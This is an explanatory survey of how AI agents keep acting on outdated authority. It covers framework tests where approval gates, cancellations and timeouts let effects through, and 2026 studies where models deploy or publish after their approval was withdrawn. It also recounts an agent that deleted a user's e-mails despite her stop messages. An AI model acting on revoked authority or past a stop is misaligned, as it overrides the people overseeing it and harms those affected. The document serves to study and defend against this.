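# How AI agents keep their authority current across pauses, preemption and task reassignment

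## How an agent's authority over a task goes out of date

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. Many organisations now run agents in groups, where one agent edits code while another tests or deploys it. A person or program above them assigns the work, and may reassign it when a machine crashes, a job overruns or someone changes their mind. The agent that previously had the work can sometimes still act on it. For example, it might resume after a pause, or finish a slow step, and push a deployment based on an assignment that someone withdrew an hour earlier. This agent is acting on stale authority, which is permission or ownership that was valid when the agent learned of it but is no longer valid when the agent acts.

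Engineers met this problem long before language models existed, when they first spread one job over several computers. Most of the remedies come from their work on distributed systems.

### The parts of the system

The supervisor is the person or program that assigns work to agents and can pause, cancel or reassign it. The harness is the software around a language model that runs its tool calls and keeps its state. In a current example from UT Austin course slides, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model it calls. An agent here means a single run confined to a single task, as in Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*. Two agents may be copies of the same model on the same harness, distinguished by which one holds the task.

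An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a sent e-mail, a payment or a deployment. The sink is the service that makes the effect happen, such as a mail server, a payment service or a code repository. The commit point is the last moment, between the agent's decision and the effect, at which anyone can still withhold the effect. This definition follows *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint on agents that act on withdrawn approvals. An agent that drafts, plans or rehearses on stale authority only wastes some computing. Harm to the outside world begins at the commit point, so authority has to be current then.

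People say "stop the agent" for at least six different events. They change different things.

| Event | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops executing, by someone's decision or by accident | Owner, instructions and permissions |
| Cancellation | The supervisor no longer wants the work from anyone | The agent's process and credentials, until someone removes them |
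| Timeout | The supervisor stops waiting | Everything about the agent, which may be running normally |
| Preemption | The supervisor takes work away from an agent that is still running and still holds it | The agent's process and its copy of the instructions |
| Reassignment | Another agent becomes the owner | The old owner's process, and whatever it has already sent |
| Revocation | A permission or an approval ends | Ownership of the task |

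One of these events often leads to another, as when an accidental pause causes a timeout and the timeout causes a reassignment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes reassignments from retries, which look similar. A retry is a fresh attempt under the same ownership, while giving the work to a different worker raises the epoch, a number that tracks changes of owner.

### A deployment that changes hands

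Suppose there are two agents, A and B. A holds its task under a lease, a claim that expires at a set time unless A renews it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The supervisor gives agent A a deployment task, with epoch 7 and a 60-second lease |
| 20 s | The host suspends A's machine; a deploy request is ready to send |
| 60 s | The lease lapses |
| 65 s | The supervisor gives the task to agent B, with epoch 8 and revised instructions |
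| 110 s | A wakes and sends its request |
| 130 s | B makes its first write |

A sends its request 50 seconds after the lease expired and 45 seconds after B took over the task. The request also follows the old instructions. The deployment service has received nothing from B, which won't send its first write for another 20 seconds, so A's request doesn't conflict with anything.

No component here has a bug in the usual sense. Jarmak works through a very similar sequence and notes that the paused worker behaves correctly given the information it has, since nothing notified it that it had lost the work. A more capable model wouldn't help, because A finished composing the request before the suspension, and the request leaves at 110 s without another call to the model.

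### Slow or dead

A doesn't notice that it was suspended for 90 seconds because the suspension halts all of its code, including any code meant to detect suspensions. When the machine resumes, A's memory is unchanged and the processor executes the next instruction, which is to send.

Checking the lease immediately before sending would not reliably prevent this, because A can be paused between the check and the send, as Kleppmann (2016) explains in a critique of a locking algorithm for the Redis data store. If A had checked just before it was suspended, it would have correctly found about 40 seconds left on the lease. Kleppmann lists many ordinary causes of such pauses, including these: a language runtime may halt a program to reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes; other processes may take up the processor; or someone may send the program a stop signal by mistake. The database HBase once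 had a bug in which a client could pause and then act on an expired lease. Even if A never pauses, the network can delay its request. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

A clock can help A discover the gap, but only if A happens to read the time after waking and before sending. Nothing guarantees that order, and system clocks sometimes jump. Even with a correct reading, A can't tell whether the supervisor did anything during a 90-second gap, since the supervisor may have done nothing in that time.

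The supervisor has the reverse problem. At 60 s it has heard nothing, and it cannot tell whether the agent has crashed, is suspended, or is healthy but cut off by a broken network. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson gave the classic statement of this problem in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). They assume that processes may run at any speed, messages may take any length of time to arrive, there are no synchronised clocks, and the system has no built-in way to detect that a process has died. Under those assumptions, one process cannot tell whether another has stopped or is running very slowly.

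The paper's theorem shows that a single unannounced death can keep a group of machines from ever reaching a decision. The proof uses a model in which a slow machine can't be told apart from a dead one, and that problem becomes less severe when the model's assumptions are relaxed. If a supervisor could rely on fixed upper limits for network delay, process pauses and clock error, then silence beyond those limits would prove that A was dead. Kleppmann grants that a well-run data centre stays within such limits most of the time, but he objects that this isn't good enough when a mistake would corrupt data. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the field needed models with more realistic assumptions about timing, and never claimed that the problem was hopeless in practice.

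A timeout is a guess that an agent has crashed, and someone has to choose how long to wait before making it. With a 120-second lease, A would still have owned the task when it woke at 110 s, and the failure would not have happened. But a three-minute suspension would have caused the same failure, and every agent that had actually crashed would have held up its task for twice as long.

Signs that an agent is active can also mislead. The essay *My design record ruled out agent-to-agent messaging* (2026) describes a briefing that one agent session sent to another. The send reported success, but the receiving session had stopped listening two hours earlier, and nobody read the message. This is one person's anecdote, but it is common to mistake a successful send, which is evidence about the message channel, for the evidence a supervisor wants about the agent.

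### Three questions about a late request

Someone guarding the deployment service at 110 s would want to know who owns the work now, whether the instructions and approvals behind the request still hold, and what the old owner has already done. These are separate questions because each can go wrong on its own, though all three go wrong together in the running example.

Ownership changes at 65 s, and after that A shouldn't deploy, even if its instructions are identical to B's. Jarmak separates the question of who should be working on the task from the question of whose writes the sink may accept, which people often conflate. A lease or heartbeat settles only the first, because a worker whose lease has lapsed can still be running and writing.

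An agent's instructions and approvals can lapse while it still owns the task. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an agent prepares a deployment, and then the approver revokes the only approval for it. The files, the target and the specification are all unchanged, so a check that compares resource versions passes and the service deploys against its owner's policy. Only one agent was involved and ownership was never in dispute, so even a perfect record of who owned the task would not have prevented the deployment.

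A separate problem is that the new owner may not know which of the old owner's actions took effect. Suppose A had also sent a database migration at 19 s and was suspended before it could record the reply. B takes over at 65 s with undisputed ownership and fresh instructions, but still doesn't know whether the migration ran. Jarmak describes a similar hypothetical case from ordinary coding work. A worker opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a code change) and stops running before it has saved a record of doing so. The scheduler treats the work as unfinished and starts a second attempt, which opens another pull request for the same change. The operator concludes that "the agent duplicated its work", although each attempt may have been good. The fault arises in the gap between the action and its record, so refusing every later request from the first worker would not prevent it.

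### What language models add

All of this applies to any networked program, but agents built on language models make it harder, partly because their steps are long and vary so much in length. A database client that sends nothing for a minute probably has a problem, while an agent may just be waiting for a long model response or for a test suite to finish. Any fixed timeout is therefore a less reliable way to detect failure in an agent than in a conventional server.

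Many harnesses also let the model request several tool calls in one step and run them in parallel. A pause can then come when one call is complete, another is still running and a third has not been sent, so no single action describes what the agent was doing when it stopped. Stopping the model does not cancel the calls that the harness has already sent.

Karl McGuinness, who writes about authorization for agents, points out that when an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent often automatically receives its parent's workspace, tool connections and stored credentials. Nobody issues the sub-agent its own permission, so there is none to withdraw separately. The preprint survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers research on what it calls zombie agents, descendants that keep acting on delegated authority after the operator who granted it has shut down.

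A language model works from a copy of its instructions in its context window, the text it takes as input at each step. If the supervisor changes the assignment, the copy stays the same until the harness adds to it, and even then the old instruction usually remains alongside the new one. The context also doesn't show whether two seconds or two days have passed between steps unless the harness writes the time into it. UT Austin slides on authorization contrast "a freeze expressed as words the model could ignore" with a check in code that rejects the request.

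Saved sessions stretch the gap between authorization and action from seconds to days. Agent platforms store the state of a run so that a crash or a closed laptop doesn't destroy hours of work. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a design in which the harness runs apart from the container where code executes, so a container failure no longer ends the run. This is useful to users, but it also means that a run can continue after the reason for it is gone.

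### Sessions and missions

McGuinness gives a hypothetical example. Shortly before a release freeze, a team approves a coding agent to implement passkey login. The agent works for an hour, starts a sub-agent to repair tests, and opens a pull request. A reviewer then finds a risky database migration and freezes the branch, and the organisation's governance system records the approval as revoked. The harness isn't connected to that system and holds only a recoverable workspace, a list of tasks and some working access tokens. The next morning the session resumes, the sub-agent finishes its retries, and the agent updates the pull request.

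The conversation the harness restores in the morning contains yesterday's task. The freeze came later, in a different system, so unless somebody adds it to the conversation, the model's context contains no reason to stop.

McGuinness explains the failure by separating two records, the session and the mission. The session is the state that lets a run continue: conversation, checkpoints, files, tool connections, stored credentials and queues of pending work. The mission is the approved purpose of the work, together with who approved it, what it covers, when it ends and who inherits it. The harness detects restarts, token refreshes and moves to another machine, which affect the session, but it may detect none of the events that affect the mission, such as a revoked approval, a frozen branch or an overspent budget. An intact session shows that the agent can continue, but whether it is still authorized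 to do so depends on the mission record, which most harnesses never check, according to McGuinness.

He also argues that sessions are a worse place to keep authority than access tokens. When a token expires, the agent has to return to the issuer to renew it, and the issuer can refuse. Engineers build sessions to carry work through interruptions without asking anyone. He proposes a separate service that holds the mission record and that the harness must check before it resumes. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) turns part of this into a proposed extension of OAuth, the widely used standard for granting programs limited access to accounts. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. Under the proposal, a mission can be active, suspended, completed, revoked or expired, which keeps a pause distinct from a withdrawal.

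The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft, uses the term "ghost execution" for the same pattern, in which credentials still work after their purpose has ended.

A check at resumption would have stopped the passkey agent, because the revocation came a whole night before its next action, but it would not reliably stop agent A. If A had consulted a mission service just before its machine went down at 20 s, the service would have correctly approved the request, which would still have gone out at 110 s. The Decentralized Identity Foundation concedes that a race between using a permission and revoking it is unavoidable. McGuinness therefore wants checks before every irreversible action as well as at resumption, and for high-risk work he wants the agent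 to halt when it cannot reach the mission service. Some agents would then stop while they were still authorised. He accepts this because people notice when an agent stops, whereas an agent that keeps working after its approval has ended can leave a log that shows no problem.

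## What agent frameworks do when a run is paused, cancelled or timed out

The most direct protection against stale authority is a stop command. If a supervisor could reliably halt agent A before giving its task to agent B, no late request from A would arrive. Most developers build on an agent framework, a code library that runs the model's tool calls and saves the state of the run, and frameworks come with stop controls. An approval gate pauses a run until a person accepts or rejects an action, and most frameworks also let developers cancel a run or set a time limit on it.

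*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. Every framework failed at least one of the tests that applied to it.

### What a stop should mean

Khan writes down what an operator would expect from a stop control as a contract with four clauses:

- **B1 (approval):** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the person's decision.
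- **B2 (rejection):** a rejected effect never happens.
- **B3 (resume):** each intended effect happens at most once.
- **B4 (cancellation and timeout):** once the caller has learned of the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

All four clauses apply at the commit point. A tool can keep computing after a cancellation without breaking B4, as long as it never sends its e-mail. The contract sets no deadline for the person, so a framework that held an effect forever would satisfy every clause.

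No framework promises this contract in writing. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from how vendors and practitioners describe them. LangChain, which publishes the LangGraph framework, advertises the ability to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole workflow stops. He also cites a practitioner's guide and an issue in which a maintainer recorded that the framework had no barrier covering several pending approvals. This is weak support for a standard applied to six frameworks, since he quotes vendor wording from only one of them. He accepts that only the maintainers can say whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice, and calls the gaps a mismatch between what operators are led to assume and what they get.

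### Tests without a model

Khan's core tests, which he calls probes, use no language model. Each is a tiny workflow of ordinary functions in which an "effect" is a line appended to a log at the commit point, so the log shows when and how many times each effect happened. He defined failure before running each probe, so every result is a yes or a no. He got the same results in at least three separate environments. Because the probes leave out the model, their results don't depend on a model's choices, but they also show only that a failure can happen, not how often it does.

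In the table, a worker thread is a line of execution that runs alongside the main program so that a slow tool doesn't block everything else.

| Framework and version | Effect in a parallel branch during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes, with a deadline set by the surrounding program |
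| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes, with a deadline set by the surrounding program |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | No; the SDK refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate before the action | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | Effect lands past the deadline, but before the caller hears of the timeout |
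| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate that an effect could bypass. If LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js, are counted as one design, four independently designed frameworks have a gate, and all four fail in the first column.

### How an effect gets past an approval gate

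Suppose a workflow deploys a new version of a product and e-mails customers about it in the same step. The developer has put an approval gate before the deployment.

1. The framework starts the two branches together.
2. The deployment branch reaches the gate and suspends itself.
3. The e-mail branch has no gate of its own, so it carries on and sends the e-mail.
4. The step ends, and the framework hands control back to the calling program, which can now show the approval request to a person.
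5. The person rejects the deployment. The customers already have an e-mail announcing it.

Khan calls this a sibling leak. A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because the e-mail goes out before anyone can answer the approval request. He varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds on LangGraph, and the effect occurred during the pause in 20 of 20 repetitions at every length. In another demonstration, the parallel branch sent a real web request to a local server, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

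One experiment ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes (the units of work in a LangGraph workflow), one approval gate in a random position, and up to three effects. All 577 effects that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did. Once a gate has fired, LangGraph lets the current step finish but starts no new ones.

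A further 363 effects came after the gate on the gate's own branch, and every one waited for the decision. A refund directly behind its own gate therefore waits, and the effect that leaks is a different one in the same step, without a gate in front of it. So the probes don't quite support Khan's claim that the sibling leak violates the expectation of an operator who requires approval for refunds, which is that no refund goes out before the approval.

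The dispute is about whether an approval gate covers one action or the whole run. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, approval is attached to a particular tool call, so a developer could reasonably assume it covers only that call. LangChain's phrase about pausing graph execution suggests that the gate covers the whole run. If a gate covers only one action, the e-mail in the example reflects a design mistake by the developer, who should have gated both actions. That would probably have worked here, although several public bug reports concern what happens when more than one gate is pending.

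Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can make every branch with effects wait until the gate has an answer, which loses some of the speed of running branches in parallel. It can let effects leak out before the gate has an answer. Or it can hold each effect for a separate check before release, as his own tool, SoundGate, does from outside the framework.

### How often models produce the pattern

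When the model chooses the tool calls, a leak can happen only if it requests several calls at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and gave each task to five models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential call together with a read-only call in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

The other three models appeared almost never to do it. But they also never combined two harmless lookups in 90 trials after he removed the consequential tool, when there was no need for caution. GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. He concluded that the shared service he used to reach the models might be distorting the results, so he repeated the runs by other routes. Llama 3.3 70B then combined the calls in 8% of runs and a newer Gemini model in 2%, while a newer DeepSeek model never did. The rates varied widely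 between tasks. GPT-4o produced the pattern in 75 of 100 attempts at a cleanup task but never on a transfer task, where Claude produced it 34 times.

He then connected live models to the real LangGraph runtime, using three of the tasks that had produced the pattern. Out of 1,200 runs, 215 leaked:

| Model | Runs that leaked, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
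| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 |

Whenever the model produced the pattern, the run leaked. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

The figure of 215 in 1,200 mainly measures how often models request calls in parallel on tasks chosen to encourage it, and the experiment can't show how often agents bypass human approval in general. Khan makes clear that he selected the tasks because they trigger the pattern, but he says less about the workflow's layout, which also matters. Whenever a model requested a consequential call together with a lookup, the experiment ran a workflow with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. Judging by the 363 effects that waited, if a developer had put the approval directly before the consequential action, only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause.

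Khan found less risk in tasks he hadn't written himself, which came from τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools. In 71 of them, the model requested an action of the kind that would need approval, but it never combined that action with a lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan therefore calls the gap latent, because the frameworks allow the failure but the models usually don't trigger it.

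GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, while Claude never did. This second pattern is more serious than the first because a gate on one action does not hold the others.

Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each need two actions, such as deploying a service and notifying people about it, and the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. He chose the jobs because they need two actions, but such jobs aren't unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks contain at least two consequential actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may request calls in parallel more or less often.

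### Effects that happen twice

LangGraph resumes a paused node by running it again from its first line. If the node charges a card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approval restarts the node, which charges the card again. An ordinary approval is enough to cause this duplicate charge, whereas the duplicate pull request in Jarmak's example required a worker to stop at just the wrong moment.

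LangChain, which publishes LangGraph, documents this behaviour and so disclaims clause B3. LangGraph.js shares the design and also repeats effects. The three other frameworks that Khan tested for this problem avoid it by recording finished work. Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK store completed results in the data they use to resume, and LlamaIndex restores each step's progress from its saved context. In the 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph reran the node containing the gate every time, but completed effects in other nodes ran only once. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid most of the danger by moving an effect into its own node or placing it after the gate. An idempotency key would also let the payment service recognise the repeat.

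Khan found a related fault that appears only after a crash. In one of its settings for saving state, LangGraph writes a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. If the program crashes while saving, one machine may repeat the task and its effects while another recovers correctly from the same crash point. Khan reports that several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect.

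### Effects that land after a cancellation or timeout

Most cancellation in these systems is cooperative, meaning that the caller requests a stop and the running code must reach a point where it can respond. Asynchronous Python code can respond wherever it waits for something, so a cancellation takes effect at the next wait. A blocking function on a worker thread has no such points. The caller can therefore receive confirmation that the run is cancelled while the thread is still working, and the thread can then send a payment or e-mail.

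In Khan's probes, all five Python frameworks let an effect through in this way. The OpenAI SDK runs ordinary synchronous tools on a worker thread by default. Three of the five, LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK, stopped the same tool cleanly when it was written as purely asynchronous code. LangGraph.js could not stop even the asynchronous version, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, the object that represents an operation in progress. Whether a cancellation works can depend on how the tool was written and in which language, and the person cancelling the run can see neither.

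For a supervisor that wants to reassign work, a "cancelled" status is therefore weak evidence that the old agent has finished acting. Cooperative cancellation also works only while the agent's process is running. If the supervisor in the deployment example had sent agent A a cancel message at 60 s, A could not have read it before waking at 110 s, when its next step was the deploy request.

The frameworks differ most on timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, and the effect occurred after the caller had been told of the timeout. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. The OpenAI SDK stops asynchronous tools at the deadline and raises an error if a developer tries to attach a timeout to a synchronous tool, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent, when it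 is still easy to fix.

CrewAI reports a timeout to the caller only after the overdue work is complete. The work still takes effect after the deadline, which defeats the purpose of a time limit. But this may be safer than a prompt report when work is being handed over, because a supervisor that waits for the error won't reassign the task while the old tool is still acting. However, a stuck tool can block the supervisor for as long as it stays stuck.

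Replacing the framework with a workflow engine only partly helps. Temporal, one such engine, didn't repeat completed work when a run resumed, but the other failures remained possible.

### Reports from users and fixes by maintainers

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for the same failures and found 13 direct incidents in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated execution, five parallel approvals and two cancellation. One of the cancellation incidents describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out, although Khan's own probe found no problem with timeouts.

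Thirteen is a lower bound. Nobody knows how many runs produced the reports, and LangGraph dominates the collection partly because it has the largest tracker. The reports give the weakest support to the paper's main finding. The five on parallel approvals describe approvals that the framework routed wrongly or answers that made a node run again. None describes an effect that happened while a person was still deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice such effects or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but there would also be no reports if such effects never happened.

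He reports that maintainers have fixed some of these problems. They merged a partial fix for single pauses and closed three bugs in the routing of parallel approvals in January 2026. A maintainer's request for a general barrier across several approvals was still open in July. Three pull requests propose fixing the crash fault by making LangGraph save finished results before the checkpoint that replaces them. The results in the table apply to the versions he tested and may differ in later releases.

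### What a cancel message promises

When a tool runs on another machine, the framework has to send a message to stop it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which the agent's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client that no longer wants a result should send a cancellation notice with the request's number. The server should then stop the work and send no response. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

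A cancellation notice for a payment request can cross the result on the network. If the server has already made the payment and sent its reply when the notice arrives, it ignores the notice. The client should ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled, so it discards the message showing that the money moved, even though both sides followed the rules. The client would also have no result if the server had stopped in time, so a supervisor can't tell from this exchange whether the payment was made and has to check with the payment service separately.

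A lost connection can also cancel work that everyone still wants. Over the protocol's web transport, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation.

The limits of cooperative cancellation described above apply to the server's own code. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby programmers explains that the library never forcibly ends a tool. A long-running tool has to check a cancellation token, which shows whether the client has asked it to stop. If the tool doesn't check, it runs to the end and the library suppresses its reply.

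The Model Context Protocol has an extension for longer jobs, *Tasks*, in which the server returns a task number and the client periodically checks the task's status. The server must acknowledge a cancel request, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as "completed" if the work finished first. This improves on the plain cancellation notice because a client that keeps checking can find out how the task ended. The client doesn't have to check, and it may delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the cancel request, but a supervisor planning to reassign the work would do better to keep them.

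An earlier, experimental version of the rules had stricter wording. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, a server had to reject a request to cancel a finished task with an error. If the request was valid, the server had to mark the task as cancelled, but the rules only recommended that it try to stop the work. A task could therefore be marked "cancelled" while its tool was still running. The current rules no longer guarantee that the task will be marked as cancelled, so the status a client reads is more likely to be accurate.

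Agents that delegate work to other agents may use the Agent2Agent protocol. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for independent and "potentially opaque" systems, so the agent sending a cancel may be unable to see what the other agent is doing. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the cancel operation applies to a task in progress and returns the task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* adds that a caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. This covers only updates to the caller, so an agent could stop sending them while a deployment request was still on its way to the sink.

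The protocol gives a supervisor more information about a late cancel than the plain notice for tool calls does. Its list of errors, in a copy published by General Intelligence Systems, includes one for a task that can no longer be cancelled. Redpanda's manual page for its client command, *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, describes cancellation as cooperative and notes that a task that has already finished is returned with its final state unchanged. Either response shows the supervisor that the cancel did not stop the task, but neither lists the effects the task had already produced.

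## Whether agents notice that their authority has changed

A supervisor that cannot reliably stop an agent can still tell it that its authority has ended, or give it a way to check. An agent that complies would then withhold the effect itself, without any change to the framework or the sink. This information has to reach the model before the commit point and still be in its context window when it decides, and the model has to act on it. Most of the evidence on this comes from 2026 preprints.

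### Silence, notices and status queries

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 synthetic tasks. In each task, an agent built on LangGraph read some records, prepared a change and wrote it to a local service. The system prompt allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions behind it still held. When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions, for example by moving a record to a new version.

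Some agents then got no signal, some received a factual notice along with the result of their preparation, and others could query a status tool throughout the run. He planned 36 runs per model under each condition, using services that did not check authority themselves. The table counts runs in which the agent completed its task by doing something it no longer had authority to do.

| Model | Silence | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status query after the change |
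|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's denominators are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many requests. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of the runs of six others, so Fable's figures cover only a selected subset of the work.

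Notices worked very well for the three stronger models without simply making them give up. After a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol still found an authorized way to finish in 11 of its 36 runs. When nothing had changed, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs.

A separate test shows why those unchanged runs matter. Santos-Grueiro gave each model an explicit flag that a required fact was no longer valid and let it choose only between committing and aborting. GPT committed 4 of 215 flagged changes, but it also committed none of 54 harmless ones, because the test did not allow the recheck it would have chosen. Qwen committed 207 of the 215.

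The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT queried it after its authority changed in nearly every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet queried it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell only from 30 to 22, a difference that could be partly chance. For both models, the number of runs without a query equals the number with any unauthorized effect (2 for GPT, 24 for Sonnet). This is consistent with every query having prevented the effect, but the totals alone don't prove it. Fable's totals imply that at least four of its runs queried the status after the change and still produced an unauthorized effect, perhaps because the query came after the write.

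These conditions favoured the agents, because the prompt stated the rule and the notice came from a source they had no reason to doubt. He ran each of the 18 tasks once per condition and warns against treating the results as general failure rates.

### Changes that a read could have revealed

In 14 of the 36 runs in the silent condition, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary read and wait tools. A record had a new version, a job the task depended on was no longer ready, or a page element now pointed somewhere else. In the other 22, the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the run or branch, and none of the agent's tools showed this. Any completion in those runs was unauthorized by design, however careful the agent was.

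The 14 visible changes are therefore the fairer test of attention. GPT still completed the task without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 cases where its provider returned a response. An instruction to reread the record before writing might prevent some of these failures, but it would not help with the other 22 changes.

Agent A's lost deployment task resembles those 22 because agent B had not yet written anything that A could read when it woke. A could learn of the reassignment only if the supervisor sent a notice or A asked the supervisor.

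### Why notices arrive too late

A harness can give a model new information only between steps. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing simulated environments, the harness adds notifications to the context at the beginning of each step. It also filters them. At the lowest setting it passes on only messages from the user, so the agent would not be notified of a revocation recorded by an approval service.

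If the model requests the preparation and the write in the same step, the write is sent before any notice can arrive. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions in the notice condition happened this way. To separate late notices from ignored ones, Santos-Grueiro compared matched pairs of runs in which the notice came before any write. Unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and to zero for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 in 32 pairs, so in eight runs Gemma received the notice in time and made the change anyway.

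Approval gates can remove the model's last chance to react to a change. In LangChain's approval middleware, the model reads the state and requests a write, a person approves it later, and the framework runs the write when the workflow resumes. The model takes no step between the request and the write. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the underlying record during that interval in 23 runs, and the unprotected framework applied all 28 pending writes.

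An agent can invalidate its own approval without any change from outside the run. In another case, all five models put two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a support ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain still applied the second write for every model.

Even when a notice arrives in time, the agent still has to change its plan. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents about 60% of the way through their tasks to add to the request, correct it or remove a detail. Most models almost never met the final request when they weren't told of the change. When told, Claude Opus 4.5 met it in just over half of its runs within about 15 actions. These figures don't distinguish agents that ignored the change from agents that could not do the task at all.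 The interruptions also changed what the user wanted rather than withdrawing permission, and the models date from 2025.

### Successful tasks without authority

An operator who checks only whether tasks succeed may miss this. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission that the account holder could withdraw. He withdrew it just before the agent's first change to the database. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma still made the change in all three runs, and Qwen made it in one. τ-bench's official scorer gave full credit to every run in which the agent made the change.

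No agent could have noticed a withdrawal that late, so the result reflects the scoring rather than the agents' attention. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so it could not detect a change to the permission, which Santos-Grueiro had added and stored outside that database. When he instead withdrew the permission at the agent's first status query, which returned a notice, every model that made a query held back the change, but Qwen never made one.

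He also gave the models two longer coding jobs on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. Each agent had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, test the fix, commit it and publish it to production. The release instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to staging, a separately approved test environment, if it lost its production approval.

When approval was silently withdrawn and nothing checked it at publication, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed the tests every time. When the release service checked the approval, it refused the production request, and the agents published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. None of the three used the status command before first trying to publish. GPT had queried the status tool in 34 of 36 service runs, but it did not carry that habit over to this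 different setting.

When the withdrawal was visible, all 12 runs went straight to staging. Gemma and Qwen rarely reached the publishing step, even when their approval was still in place, so their runs provide little evidence of how they handle a withdrawal.

### Rules that disappear from the context

An agent may also lose track of a limit on its authority that nobody has changed. When a conversation approaches the size of the context window, most harnesses have a model summarise it, then discard the original and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out "wait for my approval", the agent continues as though the supervisor had never written it.

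Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent connected to her inbox, to suggest e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It kept issuing deletion commands while she sent messages such as "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the account to Yue. Her screenshot shows that the stop messages had no effect, but not whether the model received them between commands.

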